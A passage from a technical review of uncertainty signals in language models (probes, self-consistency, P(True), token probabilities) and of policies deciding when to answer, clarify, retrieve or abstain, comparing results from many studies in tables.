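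Cacioli also tried to improve stated confidence by training the model on its own success rates. He sampled ten answers to each of the 2,000 training questions and turned the number of right answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The planned version used only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC fell to 0.509. An unplanned second version also included the other questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774.

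The improvement came with a drop in accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%, and the model now stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% on almost every question. Answers with a stated confidence of 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so a policy that compares expected losses would have to recalibrate the stated confidences. On the exam questions in MMLU, which were not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

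### Errors that repeat in every sample

Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and it repeats the same wrong answer in every sample on 20 of those 40. No right answer can have a higher agreement score than these 20 errors. At best they tie, and ties count half, so AUROC can't exceed

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

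Even a policy that answers only when all samples agree would give 20 wrong answers and at most 60 right ones, a selective risk of at least 25%, and drawing more samples wouldn't change this.

Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, for each of the 2,000 training questions. All ten were right on 963 questions, all ten were wrong on 729, and the other 308 had a mix. The most common answer was wrong on 893 questions, and on 82% of these none of the ten samples was right. Voting among more samples would therefore fix few of the errors, while a search or a stronger model might fix more.

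It is less clear how many of those errors agreement between samples would miss. Ten wrong replies can all name the same person or name ten different people, and agreement is low only in the second case. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency", but measures it by counting how many of the ten samples match the answer key. A deployed system has no answer key, so it can only count how many samples match one another.

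The usefulness of agreement also depends on the task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores with Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. Scores based on contradictions between sampled replies were useful for short factual answers and long articles, but less useful for questions about things that don't exist and for responses that had to stick to a given passage. Consistency is little reassurance in those cases, since a model can accept the same false premise in every sample.

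### When self-checking helps

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, with two scores from the answer's own token probabilities, the average log probability per token and the total. The tests used multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table gives the AUROC of each signal:

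| Model | ARC: average | ARC: P(True) | ARC: total | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | **0.886** | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | **0.742** |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | **0.765** | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | **0.634** |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | **0.759** | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | **0.659** |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | **0.537** | **0.562** | 0.363 | 0.503 |
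| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | **0.533** | **0.614** | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC, P(True) was the best signal for the three models that answered 49% to 60% of the questions correctly. The other two answered about 28% correctly, little better than guessing among four options, and a model that can't pick the right option is unlikely to recognise it when checking. DeepSeek-R1-Distill normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the experiment scored the options directly, so its result may be a poor guide to how well it checks answers in ordinary use.

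The gains were much smaller on TruthfulQA. For Qwen2.5 7B, P(True) beat the average log probability by 0.074, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 0.129. For TinyLlama, P(True) fell to 0.363, so wrong answers usually got higher scores than right ones. A model with a misconception may apply it both when answering and when checking. Phalod offers this explanation only as an interpretation, because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

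With Qwen2.5 1.5B, P(True) has an AUROC of 0.765 on ARC but is close to chance on TruthfulQA, so a policy trained on ARC would learn to rely on a signal that is of little use on TruthfulQA. The wording of the check also matters. When Phalod asked the same model to audit the answer, AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620. A developer therefore has to choose the wording before training the policy and keep it unchanged afterwards.

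The total log probability is a demanding baseline because it doesn't need a second call to the model. It did better than P(True) for every model on TruthfulQA, but the comparison isn't quite even because Phalod chose the answers differently for each signal. Phalod used the average log probability to choose the answers that P(True) checked, but scored the total log probability on answers chosen by the total log probability.

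### Agreement with retrieved passages

RAGTruth is a collection of model responses to passages and structured data, in which human annotators marked every claim that the source contradicts or doesn't support. It covers question answering, summarisation and data-to-text writing, where the model turns structured records into prose. ReDeEP, a detector designed for this kind of material, uses the model's internals to estimate how much a response draws on the source and how much on the model's own knowledge.

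*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) finds that ReDeEP's result depends heavily on mixing the three tasks. With Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.732 on the whole collection but 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text writing.

The overall score can be higher than the score on any of the three tasks because it also compares responses from different tasks. About 86% of the data-to-text responses contained an unsupported claim, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A detector can therefore raise its overall score by ranking data-to-text responses as riskier than the rest, even if it can't tell which data-to-text responses contain unsupported claims.

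Dubanowska and colleagues measured this effect with a classifier that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. Within any single task it is no better than chance, but on the whole collection it did about as well as the published detectors:

| Detector, with Llama-2-7B | AUROC on all of RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Flag every data-to-text response | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on activations | 0.704 |
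| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, scored by token | 0.732 |
| ReDeEP, scored by chunk of text | 0.746 |

A detector can easily learn this shortcut from the activations. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON records, and a linear probe separated them from the other prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. Linear probes that Dubanowska and colleagues trained to find unsupported claims reached 0.690 on question answering, 0.656 on data-to-text writing and 0.638 on summaries. The activations therefore contain some information about errors within each task, but much less than the overall figures suggest.

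Response length is another shortcut. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-13B, Agnimo and colleagues found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty scores. The share of responses with unsupported claims rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Among responses of similar length, length's AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. A developer can check for both shortcuts by reporting results separately by task and by length group.

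All these figures measure whether a response matches its source, not whether it is true, so an answer that follows a wrong passage still scores high. Passages can also conflict. A search for the voice of the *Jungle Book* snake may return one page about the 1967 film and another about the 2016 film, each fully supporting a different actor. A score based only on the best-supporting passage would be high for either name, hiding the conflict. A policy that also receives the lowest support score can at least detect that the passages disagree, which may be a reason to ask which film the user means.

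Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied wrong context under controlled conditions, using arithmetic instead of retrieved passages. They gave models problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. They then used linear probes to distinguish the altered problems from the originals. In five tests with Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.985. The best AUROC from token probabilities ranged from 0.574 to 0.694.

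The same probes could not predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). A policy could use such a probe to decide that the context needs checking, but not to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. The result doesn't rule out a better predictor, because Goel and colleagues trained the probes to detect altered context, not to predict failure. In standard mode, the models also solved only 23% to 31% of the original problems, which left few cases where the planted error could have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

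### How much the signals add to one another

A second signal is useful only if it contains information that the first one lacks. Agnimo and colleagues measured the overlap between scores with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores rank the same responses identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The total log probability had a correlation of at least 0.78 with a score that adjusts it for disagreement between samples, so the extra samples changed the ranking only moderately. A score based purely on contradictions between samples correlated weakly with the other leading scores, which makes it a better candidate for a second signal.

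Two signals complement each other if a model fitted with both beats the better of the two on new questions. Weak correlation between them isn't enough, since a random number is also uncorrelated with any signal but doesn't improve predictions. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and token entropy has one of 0.70. If their scores follow bell curves and their errors are independent, the best weighted sum of the two has an AUROC of 0.84. If entropy only repeats part of what the probe measures, the sum stays at 0.80. Most of the studies above report each signal separately, so we can't tell from them which case applies. The clearest evidence that signals complement each other comes from a test on new tasks by Ha and Vo, described below.

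### The same probes on another task

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, asked whether a probe learns something general about correctness. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and seven datasets:

- TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which cover general facts
- SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension
- BioASQ, which covers biology
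- SVAMP and GSM8K, which contain mathematical word problems

A separate logistic regression probe was trained on each dataset, using the activations at the end of the model's answer, and tested on all seven datasets. Probes transferred fairly well among the three datasets of general facts. AUROC dropped a lot in most other transfers, and the biology and mathematics probes in particular were of little use on other datasets.

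A linear probe gives each activation a weight, and the weights define a direction. Azizian and colleagues compared these directions across datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ but below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets. Probes transferred better between datasets with more similar directions, with a correlation of 0.59.

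They then trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, without losing accuracy. For most pairs of datasets, the probes shared fewer than 15% of the activations they used. For TriviaQA and NQ, they shared more than 30%.

These results are weaker evidence than the word "orthogonal" in the title suggests. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen's activations, two random directions have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.4 indicates a real resemblance. Many activations also rise and fall together, so two probes can use different activations and still produce similar scores. Similarity of direction accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer (0.59² = 0.35). The drop in AUROC is more direct evidence that the probes depend on the task.

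Training on more tasks didn't solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues held out each of seven datasets in turn and trained a probe on the other six, and AUROC fell substantially on all seven. This was easier than testing on a new task family, because the training data often still included another set of general facts or word problems. A larger model, in which a gate chose among 16 small neural networks, did no better than the linear probe, even when they picked its settings using the test task.

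Azizian and colleagues also tested whether the six existing probes could be combined to handle the seventh task. They used labels from that task to find the best weighted sum of the six, but it still did worse than a probe trained on the task from scratch. A single probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the seven separate ones, so one probe can serve many tasks if its training data include all of them.

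A stricter threshold can limit the damage, but it rejects many right answers. In another test on held-out datasets, Azizian and colleagues wanted the system to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
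| Conformal prediction for new tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction met the target on average but missed it badly on some datasets. The version designed for new tasks was safer, but it discarded about three-quarters of the correct answers.

Dubanowska and colleagues found even weaker transfer on RAGTruth. They trained four kinds of detector on one of its three tasks at a time and tested them on the other two. Of the 24 results, 21 had an AUROC below 0.56, and the highest was 0.653. The detectors often also did poorly on the task they were trained on, so their scores could not fall much further. When trained on all of RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, the four detectors scored between 0.485 and 0.552.

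Methods that aren't trained on labelled activations can have the same problem. ReDeEP doesn't train a probe, but a developer has to choose its settings. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.622 on the Dolly dataset when Dubanowska and colleagues chose the settings on Dolly, and 0.501 when they chose them on RAGTruth.

Even the choice of signals may not carry over from one task to another. Agnimo and colleagues ranked their uncertainty scores on each task and compared the rankings. When the task changed but the model stayed the same, only about 55% of pairs of scores kept the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Changing the model but not the task had less effect. About 86% of pairs kept their order for long articles and 83% for short factual answers, but only about two-thirds did for the other two tasks.

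### Adding token probabilities to a probe

Token probabilities and entropy are defined the same way on every task, so they may transfer better than a probe's weights. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) tested whether adding them helps a probe on new datasets. Ha and Vo trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether an answer was correct from 4,096 activations in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. They then trained it again with four or five extra features based on token probabilities.

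The datasets covered factual questions, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. Among the commonsense sets, Winogrande asks the model to resolve an ambiguous reference in a sentence, and SWAG asks it to choose the likeliest continuation of a scene. RACE contains reading questions from school exams. Here are some of the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Tested on | Trained on | AUROC, activations only | AUROC, token features added |
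|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | Winogrande | 0.777 | – |
| Winogrande | TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.587 |
| Winogrande | SQuAD | 0.553 | 0.584 |
| SQuAD | SQuAD | 0.798 | – |
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.796 | – |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 0.669 | 0.782 |
| SWAG | SWAG | 0.776 | – |
| SWAG | RACE | 0.534 | 0.514 |

The extra features closed most of the gap in transfers between TriviaQA and SQuAD. On Winogrande, they raised AUROC by less than 0.04 and left it far below 0.777. Across both language models and all the transfers, including some with two training datasets, AUROC rose in 32 of 36 cases. All four decreases involved Llama-2-7B and SWAG.

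Ha and Vo attribute the mixed results to the weight the forest gave the new features. They used SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. The token features usually had the highest values, but for Llama-2-7B on SWAG several activations ranked above them. Keeping only the 300 activations most closely correlated with correctness increased the influence of the token features but didn't always improve transfer.

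Low weight can explain why the features helped so little, but not why AUROC sometimes fell, since a forest that gave them no weight would score the same as before. AUROC fell by at most 0.025, from scores already near chance. With about 2,000 test questions, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.013, so these drops may be sampling noise. The comparison also omits the token features alone, which might have transferred better than the combination.

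A policy that receives both a probe score and token entropy has the same problem. In the earlier example, the probe had an AUROC of 0.80, entropy had 0.70, and the best weighted sum of the two had 0.84. Suppose the policy keeps those weights on a new task where entropy is as good as before but the probe is no better than chance. The AUROC of the sum falls to 0.61, below the 0.70 of entropy alone. The probe received the larger weight in training because it was the better signal on familiar tasks, but on the new task it only adds noise.

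Reducing the probe to a single score keeps thousands of activations from outweighing the other signals, but the policy can still give that score too much weight. The family-based folds described earlier are a better safeguard. If the probe fails on families it hasn't seen, the policy learns to ignore it, which keeps the AUROC at 0.70 on the new task but lowers it from 0.84 to 0.70 on familiar tasks.

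The distance from a new question's activations to those of the training tasks is a further signal that might avoid this trade-off. Azizian and colleagues found that activations from different tasks form separate clusters, so the policy could use this distance to decide how far to trust the probe. When Agnimo and colleagues tested scores of this type for detecting errors directly, they were among the worst, ranking in the bottom five in up to 10 of 12 combinations of task and model. None of these studies tests them for the separate purpose of adjusting the weight of another signal.

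### Where probes have transferred

Some studies report better transfer, usually between training and test data that are more alike. Yao and colleagues trained probes on some sets of images and tested them on others. Probes that used the model's attention, which measures how much it draws on each part of the image, beat the best other trained method by 5.8% on new datasets. Probes on hidden states also averaged an abstention accuracy of 0.825 on four artificial datasets that imitate different causes of uncertainty. The model reads text in images in all these tests, so an unclear character may affect its attention and hidden states in similar ways across datasets, whereas moving from trivia to algebra changes both the skill required and the typical mistake.

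Goel and colleagues had similar success within arithmetic. They planted five types of error, such as a wrong unit or a number ten times too large, and trained the probe on four types at a time. It detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, whichever type was left out. However, the problems came from the same templates, and detecting that something is wrong with the context is a narrower task than predicting whether an answer is right.

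In an early study that Azizian and colleagues review, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects and found that the probes also worked on statements of similar form about another subject. Levinstein and Herrmann later added negations to such statements, and the probes' accuracy fell by roughly 20%. A probe can therefore work on a new subject and still depend on the form of a sentence.

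The evidence on training with many datasets is mixed. According to Ha and Vo, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on datasets from several tasks and domains, found decent transfer, and attributed it to the variety of the training data. Azizian and colleagues found no such benefit with six datasets. In Ha and Vo's tests, adding a second dataset made little difference. For Llama-2-7B on Winogrande, training on both TriviaQA and SQuAD gave an AUROC of 0.569, compared with 0.549 and 0.553 for each alone. Six datasets may be too few, especially when several test the same skill.

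Studies also use different standards for successful transfer. In Ha and Vo's experiment, a probe trained on TriviaQA and tested on SQuAD has an AUROC of 0.733. Researchers could report this as a success because it is well above chance, or as a loss because it is 0.065 below the AUROC of the probe trained on SQuAD. For a policy, the useful comparison is with signals that take less compute on the new task, such as token entropy.

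Agnimo and colleagues found that their rankings of signals held up better across language models than across tasks. Hager and colleagues trained probes on a damaged copy of a model, and the probes also worked on the original, which has the same architecture and nearly the same weights. A probe can't be moved directly to an unrelated model, because the activations have different meanings and often a different number of dimensions.

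Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. Every AUROC above comes from a model with at most 13 billion parameters, and none of the models was released in 2026. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, both from 2025, are among the newest. Larger models may be better at evaluating their own answers, since the AUROC of P(True) on ARC rose from 0.765 with the smaller Qwen2.5 model to 0.886 with the larger one. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill did worse than both despite being larger, so size isn't the only factor.

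Turning on a model's reasoning mode may also change what a signal means. In Goel and colleagues' test of Qwen3-4B, peak token entropy detected altered context with an AUROC of 0.500 in standard mode and 0.308 in reasoning mode. With reasoning on, the model tended to be less uncertain about its next token when the context contained an error. A policy trained to treat low entropy as a good sign would therefore have tended to favor the altered contexts.

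## Experiments on choosing the action

A system can have an accurate signal and still take the wrong action. To see how often this happens, researchers compare ways of choosing among actions on the same task. Sun compares a handwritten policy with a prompt that lets the model choose.

### Booking a meeting

In Sun's calendar task, a booking needs a date, a start time, a duration and a list of attendees. The user's request leaves out zero to four of these fields. At each turn the system either asks a question or tries to book, and a language model plays the user. The prompted system makes this choice itself. The policy uses a separate model call to mark each field as given or missing. If a field is missing or the last booking failed, the policy asks a question. Otherwise it tries to book. Both systems have six turns.

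| Missing fields | Granite 4 Micro: prompt | Granite 4 Micro: policy | Llama 3 8B: prompt | Llama 3 8B: policy | Llama 3 8B: policy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 45% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The row for four missing fields comes from a single request, "Schedule a meeting", which each system attempted ten times. The policy succeeded all ten times, with an average of 1.4 questions and 0.1 failed bookings. The prompted Granite model succeeded once and used up its turns, with an average of 3.0 questions and 2.9 failed bookings. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%, and ten in ten with a rate as low as 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap on this request.

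The Llama 3 results include runs with the faulty question generator described earlier. When only the duration was missing, the policy succeeded in five of ten runs, and in all ten after Sun repaired the generator. Sun tested the repair on the same requests that had exposed the fault, so the policy may succeed less often on other requests. One failure remained, on requests for a meeting with "the usual team". The signal sometimes counted this phrase as a named attendee, so nothing prompted the policy to ask who was on the team.

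All eight requests in the test are versions of one meeting with Jack, so repeating them measures how much the model varies from run to run, not how well it handles other requests. The two systems also differ in more than what chooses the action. The policy gets an extra model call at each turn, asks for all missing fields in one question and must ask before repeating a failed booking. The prompt doesn't include the last two rules. The test shows that two small models did better with an enforced procedure than with a short prompt, but not that the policy would beat a prompt that spelled out the same procedure.

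### Finding a person

Sun's second experiment, the database search mentioned earlier, comes closer to that comparison. The database holds 200 people, and the system can ask for another attribute, open a candidate's profile, or reject a profile and try another. One of the prompts includes advice based on the policy, for example that asking first is usually safer when many candidates remain, but not the policy's exact thresholds.

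With 13 candidates and two known attributes, the policy succeeded in all 20 runs, the prompt with advice in 19 and the plain prompt in 17. A difference of three runs in 20 could easily be due to chance. In a harder scenario, where the first profile was always wrong and many candidates remained, the policy and the prompt with advice both succeeded in all 20 runs.

The large gap came in a scenario where opening a wrong profile also ruled out another candidate with identical attributes. The policy updated its list of candidates and succeeded in all 20 runs. Each prompt succeeded in 7, fewer than the 12 for a system that just kept opening profiles. Sun attributes this to the prompted models not having the updated list when they chose. The scenario therefore tests the value of tracking what is known, and a developer could give the same list to a prompted model. The pattern rarely arose by itself,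 so Sun had to add ten people to the database to create it.

### Searching again or stopping

The third experiment uses 150 real search questions and a collection of 2,000 passages. The system starts with three passages and can extend the set to six and then nine. Sun counts a run as a success if the final set contains the correct answer, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the model would give that answer.

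For 50 easy questions, the relevant passage is among the first three retrieved. For 50 medium ones, it appears only after one or two more rounds of retrieval, and for 50 hard ones it never appears. The policy stops retrieving when a signal reaches 0.8. The signal is the model's judgement of whether the passages contain the answer, the similarity between the question and the passages, or a weighted average of the two.

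| Who or what decides | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra rounds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 100% | 14% | 14% | 0.11 |
| Policy, model's judgement | 100% | 88% | 18% | 1.21 |
| Policy, similarity | 100% | 90% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Policy, both signals | 100% | 94% | 18% | 1.43 |

The prompted model almost never requested more passages. In 28 of its 44 failures on medium questions, it correctly wrote that the passages did not contain the answer, but stopped anyway. Using a fixed threshold to turn the same model's judgement into an action led to much better decisions.

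Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text gives 12% and 86% where the table gives 14% and 88%. The combined signals scored 94% in the main results but 88% at the same setting in a separate test of thresholds. In that test, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased success on medium questions from 78% to 92% and the number of extra rounds on easy questions from 0.66 to 1.16.

The comparison also lacks a fixed-action baseline. A system that always retrieved nine passages would succeed on every easy and medium question, because of how Sun defined the groups, and on at least 18% of the hard ones. It would take two extra rounds per question. If the penalty is 1 for a missing answer and 0.05 for each round, as in the earlier examples, always retrieving has an average penalty of about 0.37 per question. The policy averages 0.37 with the model's judgement as its signal and 0.36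 with both signals, while the prompted model averages 0.58. The policy therefore does better than the prompted model but hardly improves on always retrieving. If the penalty for each round is 0.10, the policy averages about 0.43 with the model's judgement and always retrieving averages about 0.47, so the policy becomes worthwhile.

On hard questions the policy usually kept searching until its budget ran out. When it had both signals, it never retrieved the relevant passage in 40 of its 41 failures. A better estimate of whether the current passages were sufficient would not have helped in these cases. The policy needed another action, such as abstaining or escalating, and a signal that further searching was pointless.

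### Letting the model read its own samples

Sampled answers can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model doesn't know the answer. The amount of variation can't distinguish these cases, but the wording might. If some replies begin "in the US" and others "in Canada", the question probably has two readings. If they name different people with no such context, the model is probably guessing.

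In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) use this idea in a method called belief-augmented generation. The model answers a question ten times. It then receives the ten replies in a second prompt, chooses whether to answer, clarify or abstain, and writes the reply to the user. If it asks for clarification, another model plays a user with one particular meaning in mind. The first model then samples ten new replies and decides whether to answer or abstain.

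Baan and colleagues tested this on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search questions of which 58.5% have more than one annotated reading. The next table gives each system's accuracy on the questions it didn't abstain on. "Instructions only" means the model could choose among the same actions but did not see its samples. The last column gives the range over three wordings of the prompt.

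| Model | Always answer | Instructions only | With ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 33.9% | 41.5% | 41.7–44.7% |
| OLMo2 13B | 45.3% | 46.8% | 54.9–55.6% |
| OLMo3 7B | 24.7% | 29.5% | 39.8–52.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1% | 34.6% | 40.8–60.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 58.8–63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 67.4% | 68.4–69.8% |

The samples helped every model with every wording. However, accuracy can rise even if the system gives fewer right answers. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, then abstains on 40 questions, 35 of which it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the remaining 60 is 35/60 = 58%, but it gives five fewer right answers. For the two Qwen models, most of the gain came from abstaining. A developer can't work out which system has the lower expected loss without knowing each system's coverage as well as its accuracy. The choice of wording also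 changed Qwen3 8B's result by almost 20 points, so a developer would need a separate set of questions to choose the prompt.

The samples predicted well whether a direct answer would be right. Before any clarification, Qwen3 14B's ordinary answers were correct on 68.5% of the questions it chose to answer and on 12.2% of those it abstained on. With instructions alone, the figures were 45.2% and 19.6%.

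They were a poor guide to ambiguity. Between 55.1% and 63.9% of the questions on which the models asked for clarification were annotated as ambiguous, depending on the model, compared with 58.5% of the whole set. Instructions alone did better for four of the six models, reaching 76.7% with Gemini. One reason is that a model can wrongly attribute its own errors to ambiguity in the question. If its samples name several actors for one role, it may ask which adaptation the user means when only one exists.

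A clarifying question also helps little if the model can't use the reply. After clarification, the entropy of sampled answers fell by 54% for Gemini but only 1.7% for OLMo3 7B. Giving the models questions that annotators had already disambiguated raised accuracy by 9.6 points for Gemini but only 0.6 for Qwen3 8B.

### Counting the answers a model knows

CircleClar, the test described earlier, checks whether a model repeats each candidate answer when asked a more specific version of the question. In Tang and colleagues' method, the model abstains if no answers pass, answers if one passes and asks for clarification if two or more pass. An answer about an invented film adaptation should fail if the model can't consistently name the actor in it, but a false answer will still pass if the model repeats it every time.

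At the paper's settings, CircleClar makes 39 model calls for a question with three candidate answers: 6 to list answers, 3 to write the specific questions and 30 to answer them. It also uses another model to group equivalent answers. Belief-augmented generation makes 11 calls before any second round.

Tang and colleagues compared CircleClar with belief-augmented generation and two prompts, using four models from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5. Overall, CircleClar had the highest accuracy averaged over the three actions. Explaining the rule in a prompt brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction. In most settings, belief-augmented generation did about as well as always taking the same action.

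This doesn't contradict the gains that Baan and colleagues found, because the two experiments define success differently. Baan and colleagues score the final answer to a simulated user, whereas Tang and colleagues score whether the action matches the number of correct answers that the model knows. They count those answers with a stricter version of CircleClar's check, which gives CircleClar an advantage. Their score also excludes readings that the model doesn't know.

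The main test contains only ambiguous questions, so it provides little evidence about needless clarifying questions. On 100 unambiguous questions, CircleClar recovered exactly the answers the model knew 67% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. It therefore asked needlessly on at most 16% to 33% of them. The true rate is probably lower, because some of its mistakes would have been wrong single answers or needless abstentions.

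Annotation errors affect all of these figures. AmbigQA labels "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous, although it is just a two-part question. Tang and colleagues corrected and supplemented 100 questions by hand, and CircleClar's advantage in detecting ambiguity was clearest on this cleaner set.

### Learning when to stop asking

The policies above are fixed rules or prompts, whereas Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) train a policy in *When to Ask, When to Answer*. Their task comes from shopping dialogues in which a customer refers to an object, such as "that jacket", and the system has to work out which one. It can ask up to three questions about attributes such as brand, price or position. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question asked.

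A copy of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the task and then frozen, writes one possible question and one possible answer at each turn. A separate chooser learns to predict the reward from each option and picks the one with the higher prediction. Its inputs include the number of objects that still fit the customer's replies. The chooser has 27.7 million trained parameters but also runs the 7-billion-parameter model to read the dialogue, so it is larger and slower than a policy that maps a few signals to an action.

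| Method | Asked when no question was needed | Failed to ask when one was needed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no task instructions | 51.9% | 73.9% | 0.486 |
| Never ask | 0% | 100% | 0.584 |
| Ask if confidence is below 0.6 | 0% | 40.2% | 0.646 |
| Ask exactly once | 100% | 0% | 0.684 |
| Fine-tuned model decides | 0% | 0% | 0.938 |
| Separate chooser | 0% | 0.1% | 0.940 |

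When the untrained model decided when to ask, it did worse than a policy of never asking. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the basket or help with something else, not attempts to clarify. Asking only when confidence was low avoided needless questions but missed two-fifths of the ambiguous cases.

The trained systems scored perfectly on avoiding needless questions, but the test makes this easy. Every system receives a list of candidate objects, which contains only one object when the request is unambiguous, so the length of the list shows whether to ask. Even a model fine-tuned on just 150 dialogues almost always asked at the right times. A deployed system would first have to find the candidates itself.

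Deciding when to stop is harder. On the 48 dialogues that needed the most questions, the chooser stopped at the right time and named the right object in 56.2%, compared with 47.9% for the fine-tuned model, a difference of four dialogues. On the 184 that needed two questions, the fine-tuned model was slightly ahead, with 85.9% against 85.3%. More than 99% of the chooser's decisions followed a rule that a developer could have written by hand, which was to keep asking while more than one object remained.

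The chooser learned to pick actions from rewards alone, whereas the fine-tuned model learned from examples of the best action at every turn. Two reinforcement-learning methods started from a copy of the fine-tuned model and updated its weights, but they scored slightly lower than it did, at 0.926 and 0.918. A chooser could also adapt to a different penalty for asking questions if it were retrained on new rewards, but the experiment didn't test this because it kept the penalty at 0.1.

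### Finding the cause of uncertainty

A system that can both retrieve and ask for clarification has to work out what is missing. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfuseBench, a benchmark for this. Its 650 cases come from five datasets, and in each case the model lacks a document, faces an ambiguous question or has everything it needs but can't work out the answer. The model must choose whether to retrieve, ask the user or reason step by step.

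Liu and colleagues created cases of missing documents by taking questions that a model could answer from the right documents and removing some of those documents. If the model failed even with the right documents, they attributed the failure to its ability. They created most of the ambiguous cases by removing details from a clear question and checking that restoring them led to a correct answer. Each case therefore has a tested cause, although the cause may differ for another model.

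The six models chose the right remedy in 41% to 55% of cases. Always asking the user would have been right in 250 of the 650 cases (38%), only slightly below Llama-3-70B's 41%. Llama-3-70B recognised 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 12% of the cases with missing documents. GPT-4o was more balanced, recognising 76% and 19% respectively. For both models, about 60% of the decisions to ask the user were wrong.

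Irrelevant passages can lead the model to ask needless clarifying questions. If a user asks for the best yoga class in New York and the retrieved passage describes classes in London, the model may ask whether the user means London when it should search again. Low retrieval agreement is therefore a poor reason to clarify unless the question itself is ambiguous.

Liu and colleagues propose having the model write a follow-up question about whatever confuses it, then choosing an action based on the kind of answer that question has. If the answer is a single fact, as with "Who sang this song?", the system searches for it. If several answers would do, as with "Which city do you mean?", it asks the user. If the follow-up repeats the original question or makes no sense, the system reasons step by step.

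The system could use less compute by estimating the causes from the model's hidden states in a single pass, with one score for missing knowledge and another for ambiguous or conflicting knowledge. It could retrieve when the first score is high and reason for longer when the second is high. Training these scores requires examples labelled by cause, which a developer could create by removing documents, as Liu and colleagues did. A conflict within the model's knowledge is different from an ambiguous request, which only the user can resolve.

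All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may identify causes more accurately. The experiment also measures only the first choice of remedy. *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* found that retrieving only under uncertainty reduces the number of searches, but a system that avoids searches by asking needless questions shifts the work to the user.

### Should the model or a policy choose?

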